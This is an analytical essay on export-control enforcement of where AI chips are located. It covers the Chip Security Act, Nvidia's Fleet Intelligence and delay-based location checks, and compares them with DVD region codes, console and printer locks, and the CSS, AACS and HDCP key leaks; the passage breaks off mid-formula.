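# DRM, region locks and console jailbreaks as precedents for enforcing where AI chips are used

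## What chip location enforcement is and why old device locks bear on it

Chip location enforcement means imposing consequences based on where an AI chip is. These chips are the data-centre processors, mostly Nvidia's, that train and run large AI models. American exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to ship the most advanced ones to many countries. After delivery, BIS has little besides paperwork to show where the chips are. A buyer can resell them or pass them to a shell company, and they will run just as well in another country.

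Washington's main worry is China. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporting advanced chips requires confidence that they will not end up with the Chinese military. Smuggling makes that confidence hard to justify. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites one alleged plot involving 600 restricted chips worth $170 million. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

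Companies that sell discs, game consoles, phones and printers have tried since the 1990s to control what happens to a product after the sale. Some used region locks, which make a product work only in a set territory or only with goods from that territory. Others used digital rights management (DRM), which places technical limits on what people can do with a copy or device they hold. As with chips, the lock sits inside a machine that somebody else owns, the maker has no physical access to it, and the owner has plenty of time to take it apart. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), offers region-locked printer cartridges as a familiar example of what a regulator might one day do to a chip. It is less clear how much carries over, since console makers mostly faced hobbyists and pirates, while a chip exporter may face a government.

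### Reporting, investigating and disabling

People debating chip tracking often conflate three activities. The first is location verification, in which a verifier uses a technical or physical check to find out roughly where a chip is. Verification alone changes nothing for the person running the chip. Location enforcement begins when the result has consequences, and the other two activities are forms of it. Officials may respond to a mismatch by sending an inspector, questioning the exporter or refusing the next licence, or the chip itself may stop or slow down.

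IAPS describes a hard and a soft form of disabling. In the hard form, a chip that cannot verify its location does not work at all. In the soft form, it loses some capability, such as bandwidth for exchanging data with other chips, until the owner shows that the use is legitimate. Reduced bandwidth slows large training runs most, because thousands of processors must keep exchanging results. Both forms need on-chip control features, which IAPS treats as a future development.

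If a chip is designed to disable itself, the decision is made inside the chip, in the holder's own building, and anyone who removes the check has a working chip. With reporting and investigation, officials out of the holder's reach make the decision. Removing the reporting function gains the holder much less, because IAPS lists chips that have stopped reporting among the things a regulator would want to notice.

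A missing response from a chip is a weak clue, because chips fail, owners scrap them, and data centres change their network connections. A good argument for disabling chips is that once one is running in China, American investigators can punish the middleman but cannot easily get the chip back, whereas a lock that held would make it useless to whoever had it. However, a faulty check could also switch off an honest customer's data centre.

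### How a chip can prove where it is

Satellite positioning, the obvious method, works badly against someone determined to cheat. According to IAPS, GPS is accurate to about three metres in good conditions, but equipment costing around $200 can fake the signal, and reception inside a data centre may be poor. Positioning from cell towers or wifi routers typically needs an extra antenna and relies on infrastructure that attackers have often manipulated. IAPS favours a method based on signal delay, which locates a chip only to within roughly 10 to 1,000 km but is much harder to spoof.

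It works as follows. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and returns the result. The landmark checks the signature and stops the clock. Because the signal had to go there and back, the chip cannot be further away than half the distance a signal could cover in that time:

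distance ≤ (signal speed × round-trip time) / 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, that rules out China, since even Hainan island is almost 2,000 km away. Ruling out a country is harder when the landmark is near its border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from Chinese territory, so a reply to a landmark there would have to arrive within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and ordinary routing and processing delays could use up that time.

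A cheat can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive early. Delay widens the circle in which the chip might be, so the chip fails to prove that it is somewhere permitted, rather than producing a false proof. Forwarding the question to a chip elsewhere does not help, because it also adds delay. If a computer in Singapore forwards the landmark's number over fibre to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the answer takes at least 26 milliseconds to come back.

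Cables take indirect routes and routers queue traffic, so the true distance is usually well below the bound. A verifier might tighten the estimate by assuming typical delays, but IAPS warns that an adversary with dark fibre (private cable free of other traffic) could then answer faster than the verifier expects. Radio signals through air are faster than signals in fibre, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier allowing for radio links would have to raise the bound for the same 10 milliseconds to 1,500 km.

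The other, more serious complication is that somebody could copy the secret key out of the chip in Shenzhen and load it into a computer next to the Singapore landmark. The reply would then arrive on time with a valid signature, and the formula would place the chip in Singapore. Physics protects only the timing, so the scheme also depends on the chip's owner being unable to extract the key. DRM systems also had to keep secrets from the owners of the devices they ran on, and their record at this is the main reason to study them here.

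IAPS estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It expects such a system, combined with a central registry of chips, to keep most non-state adversaries from spoofing chip locations on a large scale.

### The Chip Security Act

The leading American proposal is the Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, which Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026. The bill does not require tracking, despite its reputation as a tracking bill. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) summarises the committee version as requiring exporters to adopt security mechanisms, which could be on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. Rehman (2026) reads it the same way in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, with the Commerce Department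 picking from about four options, any one of which can suffice.

The newest public wording comes from Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a text dated 28 June that would add the measure to the annual defence bill. It allows these mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from a reliable company, normally one with an American headquarters, that it still controls the chips and can account for all of them;
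- location checks by ping against a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware (the low-level software built into a device);
- anything else that the Commerce Secretary finds can show, "with significant confidence", that nobody has diverted the chip.

The bill calls the company's statements "attestations", a word that has a different meaning in computer security, explained below. The rules would apply to chips for data centres outside the United States, but not to chips inside the country. Commerce would have 270 days from enactment to propose regulations and a year to finish them. It could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

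Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, makes two criticisms that seem fair. Audits on a predictable schedule give a cheat time to move things before the auditor arrives, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. The bill's deadline has also grown from 180 days in the May 2025 version to one year. The June text weakens a reporting duty as well. The March wording that Rehman quotes required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, but the June text says only that the rule "may" include one. Without that duty, a failed check need not be reported to anyone able to investigate it.

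Supporters can answer fears of a remote shutdown by pointing to a clause on how to interpret the bill, which the June text keeps. Under that clause, nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device work only inside a set area.) The clause does not ban these mechanisms. It also preserves the Secretary's other export-control powers, and a chipmaker could still build a lock voluntarily. As of June, the bill is about reporting, with some support for investigation.

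Support for investigation is modest. The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee version to require ten more full-time staff at BIS, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Those staff would also write the regulations and process licence applications.

Two years after the bill's enactment, and annually for three years after that, Commerce would have to assess possible enhancements, including ways to stop people tampering with chips or disabling the mechanisms. Huizenga's text requires each assessment to estimate the cost of defeating those methods at scale. Consoles, phones and discs offer several decades of evidence on that kind of cost.

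The measure's inclusion in the defence bill became more likely late in the year. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the July move to add three China-focused export measures to the bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays Politico. Faisal reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, that Scott's approval was the last one needed, and that the text might appear within days. As of 4 December, the final wording had not appeared, so it was not yet known whether the kill-switch clause would remain.

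### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors and promised to keep checking customer sites in person after shipment.

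Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is free. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes it as a managed service, also available as an open-source project, that maps a customer's processors, monitors their health and cryptographically verifies their integrity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses server data and communication delays to locate processors. The industry had opposed the Chip Security Act, but Newsroom America relayed an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable.

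Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date, no list of covered chips and no penalty for operators who decline. It also repeats, at third hand, an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that ping-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A customer in China can rent time on a processor that never leaves Malaysia, and the Commerce Department announced a separate rule against that on 16 November, as reported in IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

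Fleet Intelligence is a reporting tool, and Nvidia has not announced that it will disable anything. Nvidia does have commercial leverage over firms that want to buy again, but little over a smuggler who plans to disappear after one shipment. A sales executive at one Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that the partner would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips.

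### The parts of a device lock

Most past device locks and most designs for enforcing where AI chips are used share a few components, including digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

When a device powers on, it first runs the boot ROM, code that is fixed in the chip at the factory and can't be updated. The boot ROM and a few keys stored beside it usually form the root of trust, which everything else in the device relies on. In secure boot, the boot ROM checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it, that piece checks the one after, and so on. If any signature is wrong, the device halts.

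Attestation extends this trust beyond the device. The chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running, and a remote verifier checks the signature. IAPS treats location verification as a special case of attestation and gives mobile phones as an everyday example. A phone sends its serial number to the network, which blocks the phone if the number is on a list of stolen handsets. Nvidia supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin processors, according to a Tech Times report cited by Voltgrid News, so older chips would need some other check.

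The stolen-handset list also illustrates revocation, which means withdrawing trust from a leaked key or a compromised device. Revocation works only if the maker knows which key leaked and the device needs outside authorization. A machine that never goes online can keep working after revocation.

Attackers often look for a programming mistake in the boot ROM or in later software. If they find none, they can try fault injection, also called glitching, which disturbs the chip's voltage, clock or reset signal at a precise moment so that the chip skips or corrupts an instruction. With luck, the chip skips the instruction that would halt the device after a failed signature check.

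How many devices an attack can defeat matters more than how clever it is. A class break is a single discovery that defeats every device of a type with little extra work for each, as when someone publishes a key that all the devices share. A per-device attack must be repeated on every unit and may require soldering. Work on one device can also lead to a class break, because an attacker may spend months inducing faults in one machine and extract a secret that unlocks all the others.

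These distinctions affect which precedents apply to each kind of enforcement. Someone who breaks secure boot on a chip can delete a rule that shuts it down abroad, so console jailbreaks closely resemble attacks on disabling. Breaking secure boot is not enough to beat a delay check, because the altered chip is still too far from the landmark. The attacker needs the key itself, so the history of stolen keys is a better guide to attacks on delay checks.

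### Four measures of how well a lock held

Locks as different as a disc's region code and a phone's boot ROM become comparable with the same four measurements.

1. The time from first sale to the first public break, which shows how long the design resisted skilled people.
2. The time until ordinary users could buy or run a break. A laboratory demonstration and a cheap gadget on a market stall are very different threats to a maker.
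3. The share of units the break affected. Makers often correct a flaw in later production, which leaves the older units open and the newer ones shut.
4. Whether the maker could repair the damage, by a software update, by revocation or only by selling new hardware.

For AI chips, the second figure is most relevant to small smugglers, who need a method they can buy. The first is more relevant to states, which can do their own research, but even that figure may overstate the lock's strength.

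All four figures may overstate how long a lock held, because they count only breaks that somebody made public. The consumer record is fairly complete, since hobbyists publish for credit and pirates sell what they find. But an intelligence service that found a way into a chip would have strong reason to keep it secret, and a secret break can't be dated. The time to first public break is therefore only an upper limit on how long a lock held.

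A lock can also last a long time because few people tried to break it. Attackers choose targets that offer a reward, and a maker can reduce that reward without strengthening the lock, for instance by giving hobbyists a legitimate way to run their own programs. We can therefore infer little from how long a lock lasted without some idea of who attacked it and how hard they tried, and for many products nobody recorded that.

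## Region codes on discs, game consoles and printers

The best-known region lock, the one on DVDs, held for about a year. The first players went on sale in late 1996. By October 1997, a Sydney newspaper was reporting that players from Hong Kong and Southeast Asia that ignored the lock were widely used in Australia (Elkins, 2015, *Regional Lockout*). Beating the lock took so little skill that its commercial history is more instructive than its technical one. The companies that had to build the lock were mostly not the ones that profited from it.

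Film studios profited from region codes because they released films at different times and prices around the world. A film could be out on disc in the United States while it was still in European cinemas, as happened with *The Blair Witch Project* in 1999. Its European distributor, Pathé, hired a firm to monitor sales of the American disc to Europeans. The studios wanted a lock that would stop European players from playing such discs.

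### How a DVD region code works

Every DVD carries a byte (eight binary digits) with one digit for each of eight regions. Regions 1 to 6 cover the world's countries, region 7 is spare, and region 8 is for places such as aircraft and cruise ships. A 1 means that the disc must not play in that region. The factory stores a region number in each player, and when someone inserts a disc, the player looks up the digit for its own region. For a player from region r, the rule is:

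play the disc if (disc byte AND 2^(r−1)) = 0

AND compares two numbers digit by digit and keeps only the 1s they share. A disc meant only for region 1, the United States and Canada, has the byte 11111110. An American player compares it with 00000001, gets zero and plays the film. A French player, from region 2, compares it with 00000010, gets a nonzero result and doesn't play it. A disc whose byte is all zeros plays everywhere.

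The region check involves no secret. A cipher called CSS scrambles the film, but the region flag, as Elkins notes, scrambles nothing, so a player that skips the check still shows a perfect picture. No law required manufacturers to include the check, but a contract did. Players need secret keys to unscramble CSS, and according to a description of the licence hosted by Tech Insider, a manufacturer could get those keys only by agreeing to a set of design rules. A paper written for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) around the end of 1999 calls the CSS licence the "vehicle" for regional control. A manufacturer that rejected region codes could not have sold players that showed Hollywood films.

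A DVD player cannot detect which country it is in. The region code ties discs and players to the market they were made for, and the player checks only that the disc's market matches its own. An American who moves to Paris with a player and discs can still watch them, while a neighbour with a French player cannot play the same discs.

A similar code on an AI chip would not stop smuggling. If a processor made for Singapore ran only software made for Singapore, a smuggler could ship both to Shenzhen and they would work. Region codes are a precedent for building a rule into a device that someone else owns, but not for locating the device.

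The studios based the regions on commercial worries. Elkins cites a studio memo that explains some of the choices. The studios grouped Mexico with the rest of Latin America partly because Mexican discs would be cheaper and might end up in the United States. They put Australia in a different region from the United States because English-speaking Australians could easily use American discs. China has its own region because of piracy, and Japan shares one with Europe. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, said there was "no geographic logic" to the divisions.

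### Computer drives and the five changes

On a computer, the drive reads the disc and a separate program decodes the film, so either could check the region. The first drives followed a specification called RPC-1 (Regional Playback Control, phase 1). They had no hardware support for regions, according to Microsoft's *Sources of DVD Region Information* and a drive maker's manual, ManualsLib's *DVD Region Code*. The decoding program checked the region instead. Elkins says that a user could set the region only once, but the setting was stored in software that the owner could replace.

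In 2000 the licence moved to RPC-2, which stored the region setting and a counter of region changes in the drive's firmware. The owner could change the region up to five times, after which the drive stayed in the last region chosen. Moving the drive to another computer or reinstalling the operating system made no difference. RPC-2 also suited manufacturers, who had complained that region coding stopped them from redirecting stock wherever demand was highest.

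Owners who wanted more than five region changes rewrote the drive's firmware. Some altered versions turned the drive into an RPC-1 model, and others reset the counter each time the drive was powered on. RPC-2 had made the check harder to reach, but the drives still accepted firmware that their makers had not approved, which secure boot is designed to prevent.

### Why manufacturers undermined the lock

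The studios made region coding a condition of releasing films on DVD. Manufacturers accepted it to get the films and gained nothing else from it. In 1996 *The Independent* wrote that consumer electronics companies "hate regional coding", and Elkins describes years of bargaining in which the studios demanded the lock and the hardware companies resisted. Once films were coming out on DVD, each manufacturer had a reason to cheat, because a player that took every disc was more attractive to buyers and any loss in cinema ticket sales fell on the studios.

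A manufacturer could avoid openly breaking the licence by including the check but making it easy to switch off, for instance with a code typed on the remote control. Owners then shared these codes online. The licence required the protections to be hard to defeat, but WIPO's paper says the exact meaning of this requirement was controversial. The paper attributes "widespread flouting" of the regional system in 1998 and early 1999 to how easily some players could be defeated.

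The licence let the studios seek court orders to keep non-compliant products off the market. WIPO's paper reports that compliance had since improved because licensees were paying more attention to the requirement and more discs coded for regions outside North America had come out. The second reason suggests that part of the demand for unlocked players came from people who could not buy the films at home. The improvement was either brief or limited, and in November 2000 the trade magazine *Billboard* ran the headline "DVD Regional Coding Not Working".

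In *How Much Do Consumers Value Interoperability?*, Erickson, Rodriguez-Perez and Sinha (2017) tried to estimate how much an unlocked DVD player was worth to buyers from prices on Amazon's American site. On 15 July 2016 they collected the listings for all 277 home DVD players that had appeared there since the start of 2010 and recorded the lowest price on offer for each, new or used. They also noted which sellers advertised playback of discs from more than one region, of Video CDs (an older format) or of Xvid files, a common format for downloaded films, including pirated ones.

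A simple comparison of averages would mislead, since a region-free player might also be a better machine. The researchers therefore matched players that had a feature with the most similar players that lacked it. They matched on brand, age, picture upscaling and USB ports, and also on the condition of used players and the seller's rating. The average differences in price were:

| Advertised feature | Price difference | Standard error |
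|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | +$19.07 | $7.74 |
| Discs from several regions | +$37.56 | $21.94 |
| Xvid files | +$30.36 | $10.45 |
| Video CDs | −$0.49 | $8.04 |

The average player in the sample cost $63.91, so a premium of $37.56 for multi-region playback would be very large. The estimate is also imprecise, since only about one player in six had the feature and the standard error implies a 95% range from about −$5 to +$81. A separate regression by the same researchers found no clear effect of multi-region playback on price. However, multi-region players ranked significantly higher in Amazon's sales.

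The true premium may have been larger in other places and years. American buyers had the least use for foreign discs, because most films came out in the United States first. By 2016 many players shipped without a working lock, and the study would have counted as locked any player that owners could unlock with an unadvertised code, which would shrink the measured difference. However, these are asking prices, and nobody knows how many buyers paid them. The study supports the modest claim that manufacturers had something to gain by leaving the lock out.

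This conflict of interest may be the part of the DVD story most relevant to AI chips. Like makers of DVD players, Nvidia earns its money from hardware, and others bear most of the harm when a chip is diverted. A rule that requires a location check without saying how hard it must be to defeat invites the same half-hearted compliance that the CSS licence got. But the American government has more leverage than the studios had, because it can refuse export licences to a company that builds a check badly.

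### Region Code Enhancement

The studios could change only new discs, because the players already in people's homes had no network connection for updates. In late 2000 they introduced Region Code Enhancement (RCE), starting with Columbia TriStar's release of *The Patriot*.

RCE discs were meant to catch players that passed the old check only because they accepted every region. Each disc had the same all-zero region byte as a disc that plays everywhere, so every player would start it. A small program on the disc then read the player's region setting. If the setting was region 1, the film began. Otherwise, the screen showed a map of the world's regions and the controls stopped responding.

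The new check relied on a region number supplied by the player it was meant to restrict, so a player passed if its owner could set it to region 1 by hand. Some region-free players kept using the region that had worked for the previous disc, so the owner could briefly play an ordinary American disc and then insert the RCE disc. Elkins cites trade reports from November 2000, within weeks of the launch, that RCE was failing to stop region-free players.

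A chip whose software just reported its location would have the same weakness, because the owner could alter the report. The signal-delay method avoids this problem.

### The regulators' objections

Governments gave the DVD lock little support at best, and some opposed it. In December 2000 Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, warned consumers to be careful when buying a player. It called the system "an artificial barrier" that limited competition from imported discs, and said it was investigating whether the barrier let studios charge Australians more. Australian shops could not legally import films for resale, but individuals could buy them abroad for their own use, and the lock interfered with those lawful purchases. The ACCC's chairman, Allan Fels, said in 2003 that the arrangement was a private agreement to divide up the world market and was probably unlawful.

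Many countries had also begun to ban tools for defeating technical locks on copyrighted works. If courts read such a ban broadly, they would be enforcing market divisions that companies had created privately. In a submission to the Australian Parliament, the ACCC warned that copyright owners might use the law against resellers of modified DVD players. It had already intervened in a case that Sony brought against a man who sold modchips, small circuits that let a PlayStation play foreign or copied discs. By March 2006 the trade press was reporting that Australia's High Court had ruled that the ban did not cover region coding. New Zealand's copyright law also does not protect locks that only divide markets.

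Objections elsewhere had less effect. The European Commission opened an inquiry in 2001 and dropped it after finding that prices in the two regions it compared had converged. In its 2003 review of exemptions from the ban, the US Copyright Office received more public complaints about region codes than about any other issue, but it still refused to exempt people who bypassed the codes.

Region coding had an economic defence. If a seller can charge less in poor countries without the cheap copies flowing back to rich ones, more people may be able to buy the product. Higher disc prices in Australia could also have made producing Australian films more attractive. In 2002 the economists Emily Dunt, Joshua Gans and Stephen King acknowledged the point about Australian films but concluded that such price discrimination often causes a social loss.

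With AI chips, the US government itself wants the restriction, so a chip smuggler in the United States could not expect the help that Australian importers got from their competition regulator. In China, the authorities might well take the smuggler's side.

### Fewer regions on newer discs

Blu-ray, the high-definition disc released in 2006, has three regions, down from six for DVDs. Region coding is optional for Blu-ray distributors, whereas the studios had effectively required it for DVDs. Ultra HD Blu-ray, released in 2016, has no region codes.

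Ten years after unlocked players had spread through Australia and the DVD lock had failed there, at least one studio still wanted region codes. New Line released *Hairspray* on Blu-ray in November 2007 but held back the version for HD DVD, a rival format, until early 2008. Elkins attributes the delay to HD DVD's lack of region codes. The studio still thought a lock that some viewers could bypass was worth having, because it would protect some cinema ticket sales.

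That reasoning applies only partly to chips. A studio could tolerate a few per cent of viewers watching imported discs. A chip exporter trying to slow smuggling might also accept some leakage, but one determined buyer with several thousand chips could do much of the damage the policy is meant to prevent.

### Game consoles

With consoles, the company that built the lock also benefited from it, because console makers usually sold the machine at little or no profit and earned their money from licence fees on games.

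Nintendo released its first major console, the Famicom, in Japan in 1983 and later sold it in America as the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES). The American version contained a lockout chip, the 10NES, which had to exchange signals with a matching chip in the cartridge before a game would start. Nintendo used the chip mainly to force outside developers to get its approval. Elkins does not count it as a region lock, but Nintendo issued the chip in regional versions, so a European cartridge would not start in an American console.

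Nintendo relied on the shape of the plug to block Japanese games. Cartridges for the Famicom, its Japanese console, had 60 contacts, while NES cartridges had 72. A few early NES games contained a Famicom board with a converter attached, and enthusiasts sought them out for the converters. The next generation of consoles, Sega's Genesis and the Super Nintendo, used plastic tabs to stop foreign cartridges from fitting. Owners cut the tabs off or sanded down the cartridges.

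Sony's PlayStation, released in 1994, moved the region code onto the disc, where software checked it. Microsoft stopped requiring region locks with its first Xbox in 2001, leaving the decision to each game's publisher. Sony did the same with the PlayStation 3, and by all accounts only one publisher ever locked a game for it. Atlus locked *Persona 4 Arena* in 2012 because the dollar was weak against the yen and it feared that large numbers of cheap American copies would be imported into Japan. Publishers used the lock more often on Microsoft's Xbox 360, sometimes for a single country. Of all the versions of *Grand Theft Auto V* for the two consoles, only the Japanese Xbox 360 version was locked.

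In spring 2013 Microsoft tried to return to region locks, announcing that its next console, the Xbox One, would have them and would also have to connect to the internet once every 24 hours to play games. Customers were furious, and Sony quickly promised that the rival PlayStation 4 would be region-free. Microsoft dropped both restrictions on 19 June, within weeks of its announcement. That summer Nintendo faced a petition and an online campaign against the region locks on its Wii U and handheld 3DS, but it kept them. It made its next console, the Switch, region-free in 2017.

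Some region locks remain. Many consoles that play games from anywhere still apply region codes to films on DVD and Blu-ray. The version of the Switch that Tencent sold in mainland China could connect only to Chinese servers. Nintendo sells a cheaper version of the Switch 2 in Japan that works only in Japanese and only with Japanese accounts, so it is of little use to foreign buyers looking for a lower price.

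Online stores have also taken over some of the enforcement once done by region locks on the console. Sony's PlayStation Vita, a handheld console, accepted game cards from any country, but its online store was regional. Microsoft let Xbox One owners buy from any of its regional stores if they had a payment method valid in that region. Microsoft runs these checks on its own servers, so customers cannot bypass them by modifying the console's hardware. AI chips can run without an online store, so chipmakers have less to withhold, though they do control software updates, repairs and future sales.

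### Printer cartridges

Printer makers still use region locks. HP began coding ink cartridges by region in the mid-2000s, when a weak dollar made American cartridges cheap for Europeans. A chip on the cartridge carries the code, and the printer rejects a cartridge from the wrong region. A customer who moves abroad can ask HP to reset the printer.

As a model for chips, these cartridges have the same limitation as DVDs. A printer does not detect what country it is in, so it will print anywhere if the owner brings enough of the right ink. The lock works commercially because ink runs out and the owner has to keep going back to a seller. The nearest equivalent for a chip would be an operating licence that expires. If the issuer required a new location check for each renewal, a smuggler could not stock up on renewals in advance.

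Unlike makers of DVD players, HP also has a motive to make the lock work. It earns much of its printing profit from ink, so an imported cartridge costs it money directly.

### Why most companies gave region locks up

Circumvention doesn't explain well why companies dropped region locks, because they kept using them long after customers had found ways around them. The studios knew by 2000 at the latest that the DVD lock was widely bypassed, and they still put region codes on Blu-ray six years later. Nintendo's customers had been cutting off plastic tabs to get around its lock since the early 1990s, and Nintendo went on locking its home consoles until 2017. Companies can keep using a broken lock for a long time if it still deters ordinary customers. WIPO's paper describes the industry's stated goal as "keeping honest people honest" and says the companies were explicitly not trying to stop professional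 pirates.

Simultaneous worldwide release is a better explanation for films. Once a film opens everywhere in the same week, studios have much less reason to keep American discs out of Europe. Piracy helped bring this change about, because the gap between release dates gave pirates time to sell copies before the official version arrived. The video rental chain Blockbuster complained in 2003 that region codes were helping pirates in this way. Circumvention may therefore have mattered indirectly, by making staggered releases less profitable. This does not explain what happened with consoles, since games never had a cinema run to protect.

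Microsoft's reversal in June 2013 makes customer anger the best-supported explanation for why console makers dropped region locks. But customers were objecting to several restrictions at once, and the daily online check drew at least as much attention as the region lock. Anger also seems to have worked only when customers could switch to a competitor. Microsoft was about to lose customers to Sony, while people who wanted Nintendo's games had no alternative, and Nintendo kept its region lock for four more years. Online shops probably made the decision easier, because a company that sells more of its games through regional accounts loses less money by unlocking the disc drive.

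Price gaps explain the exceptions. Atlus, HP and Nintendo all locked products that were much cheaper in one country than in another. Companies seem to have kept region locks where the price gap was worth protecting and dropped them where it had narrowed or where customers could switch to a competitor.

On that reading, the retreat is weak evidence that governments would abandon a location lock on AI chips. The US government wants to keep advanced chips out of China for security reasons, which do not depend on release dates or prices. Commercial pressure could still matter, since a foreign data centre that objects to the lock may be able to buy from a chipmaker that does not use one, much as Microsoft's customers could turn to Sony.

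## Secret keys shared by millions of players and screens

Unlike the region flag, the encryption on a DVD depended on secret keys. Encryption normally protects a message from everyone except its recipient, but a studio that sells a disc wants the buyer to watch the film and not copy it. The key therefore has to be in the buyer's home, inside equipment that the buyer can open.

The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypted DVDs, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) encrypts Blu-ray discs, and High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts the picture on its way from a player to a screen. Secret keys from all three became public. The damage depended on how many devices shared the exposed key and on whether the industry could withdraw it without disabling honest customers' equipment.

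### CSS and DeCSS

The body that licensed CSS assigned about 400 player keys to manufacturers, so huge numbers of players contained the same key. Each disc had its own disc key and held about 400 encrypted copies of it, one for each player key. A player used its player key to decrypt the matching copy, then used the disc key to unlock the film.

The keys were only 40 bits long because American export rules then restricted stronger encryption. That allows 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys, so a computer testing a million a second would try them all in 13 days.

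In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVD films and copied them to a hard disk. An anonymous collaborator had taken a player key from XingDVD, a software player whose maker had failed to hide it properly. Software players were the obvious target because the owner of a computer can inspect every instruction it runs and everything in its memory.

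The licensing body could withdraw a leaked key by leaving the copy of the disc key that it unlocked off future discs. However, every player with that key would have been unable to play new films, and home players had no connection for receiving a replacement. The leaked key would still have opened discs already sold.

Within weeks, Frank Stevenson, a programmer, published a way to compute the disc key from the disc alone. Copying programs then no longer needed a player key, so withdrawing keys would have achieved nothing. Weaknesses in the cipher cut the search from 2^40 possibilities to about 2^25, or 34 million, which took a home computer less than 20 seconds.

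CSS was broken just under three years after the first DVD players appeared. DeCSS immediately let ordinary users decrypt practically every encrypted DVD, and the industry could not fix CSS without replacing the format. Film studios won an American court order in 2000 against a magazine that had posted the program, but Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003, and copies stayed online throughout.

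### AACS and the withdrawal of single players

AACS, which reached shops in 2006, used 128-bit keys, which are too long to guess. Its designers also assumed that some keys would leak, so they looked for a way to shut out one player without affecting the others.

In this scheme, each player is a leaf of a tree. In a simplified version with eight players, every branching point has a key, and each player holds the keys on the path from its leaf up to the root. As long as no key has leaked, a new disc needs only one copy of its secret, encrypted with the root key that all eight players hold.

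If someone extracts player 3's keys, new discs must avoid every key on player 3's path. They can carry three copies of the secret, one for the branch with players 5 to 8, one for the branch with players 1 and 2, and one for player 4 alone. The seven other players can each open one of these copies, and player 3 can open none. With about a billion players (2^30), each would hold 31 keys, and shutting out one player would take 30 copies. AACS uses a variant that needs fewer copies, and their number depends only on how many players have been shut out.

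The tree worked as designed, but it did not stop the copying. In December 2006 a programmer using the name muslix64 published a tool for copying HD DVDs, which also used AACS. The tool needed the key for each film, and people read those keys out of the memory of software players. In February 2007 another hobbyist, arnezami, posted a "processing key", an intermediate value that opened every disc issued up to then. It worked on all of them because the industry had not yet shut out any player, so every disc used the same part of the tree.

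The AACS licensing body responded in April by withdrawing the keys of the affected software players, whose users had to install an update. Discs made for the new keys were due in shops in late May. Replacing the keys took more than three months, but the company SlySoft was already selling a program that could copy the new discs about a week before they arrived.

The exchange continued through later versions, and SlySoft had two lasting advantages. It did not reveal which player's keys it was using, so the licensing body had to work out which keys to withdraw. And every disc already sold could still be decrypted, because nobody could change the data pressed into it. SlySoft closed in 2016, citing regulatory requirements, and former developers continued the work under another name.

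Revoking a leaked key would be easier with a location check on AI chips, because the verifier is a server that its operator can update in a minute. Once the operator learned of a leak, it would stop accepting that key, without affecting anyone else's chip.

### How HDCP 1 made its keys

HDCP was meant to stop anyone from recording a decrypted film on its way from the disc player to the screen. Any licensed player had to work with any licensed screen, even if the two had never been connected before and had no internet connection. The designers also wanted a very cheap circuit. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues report in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that the designers told them it had to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, which ruled out the standard methods of the time.

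They chose a scheme that needs little more than addition. The licensing body, an Intel subsidiary called Digital Content Protection LLC (DCP), held a secret table S of 40 rows and 40 columns, filled with 56-bit numbers. Each device A got a public vector v_A, a list of 40 binary digits of which exactly 20 are ones. It also got a private key u_A, a list of 40 numbers that DCP computed from the table:

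u_A = S v_A mod 2^56

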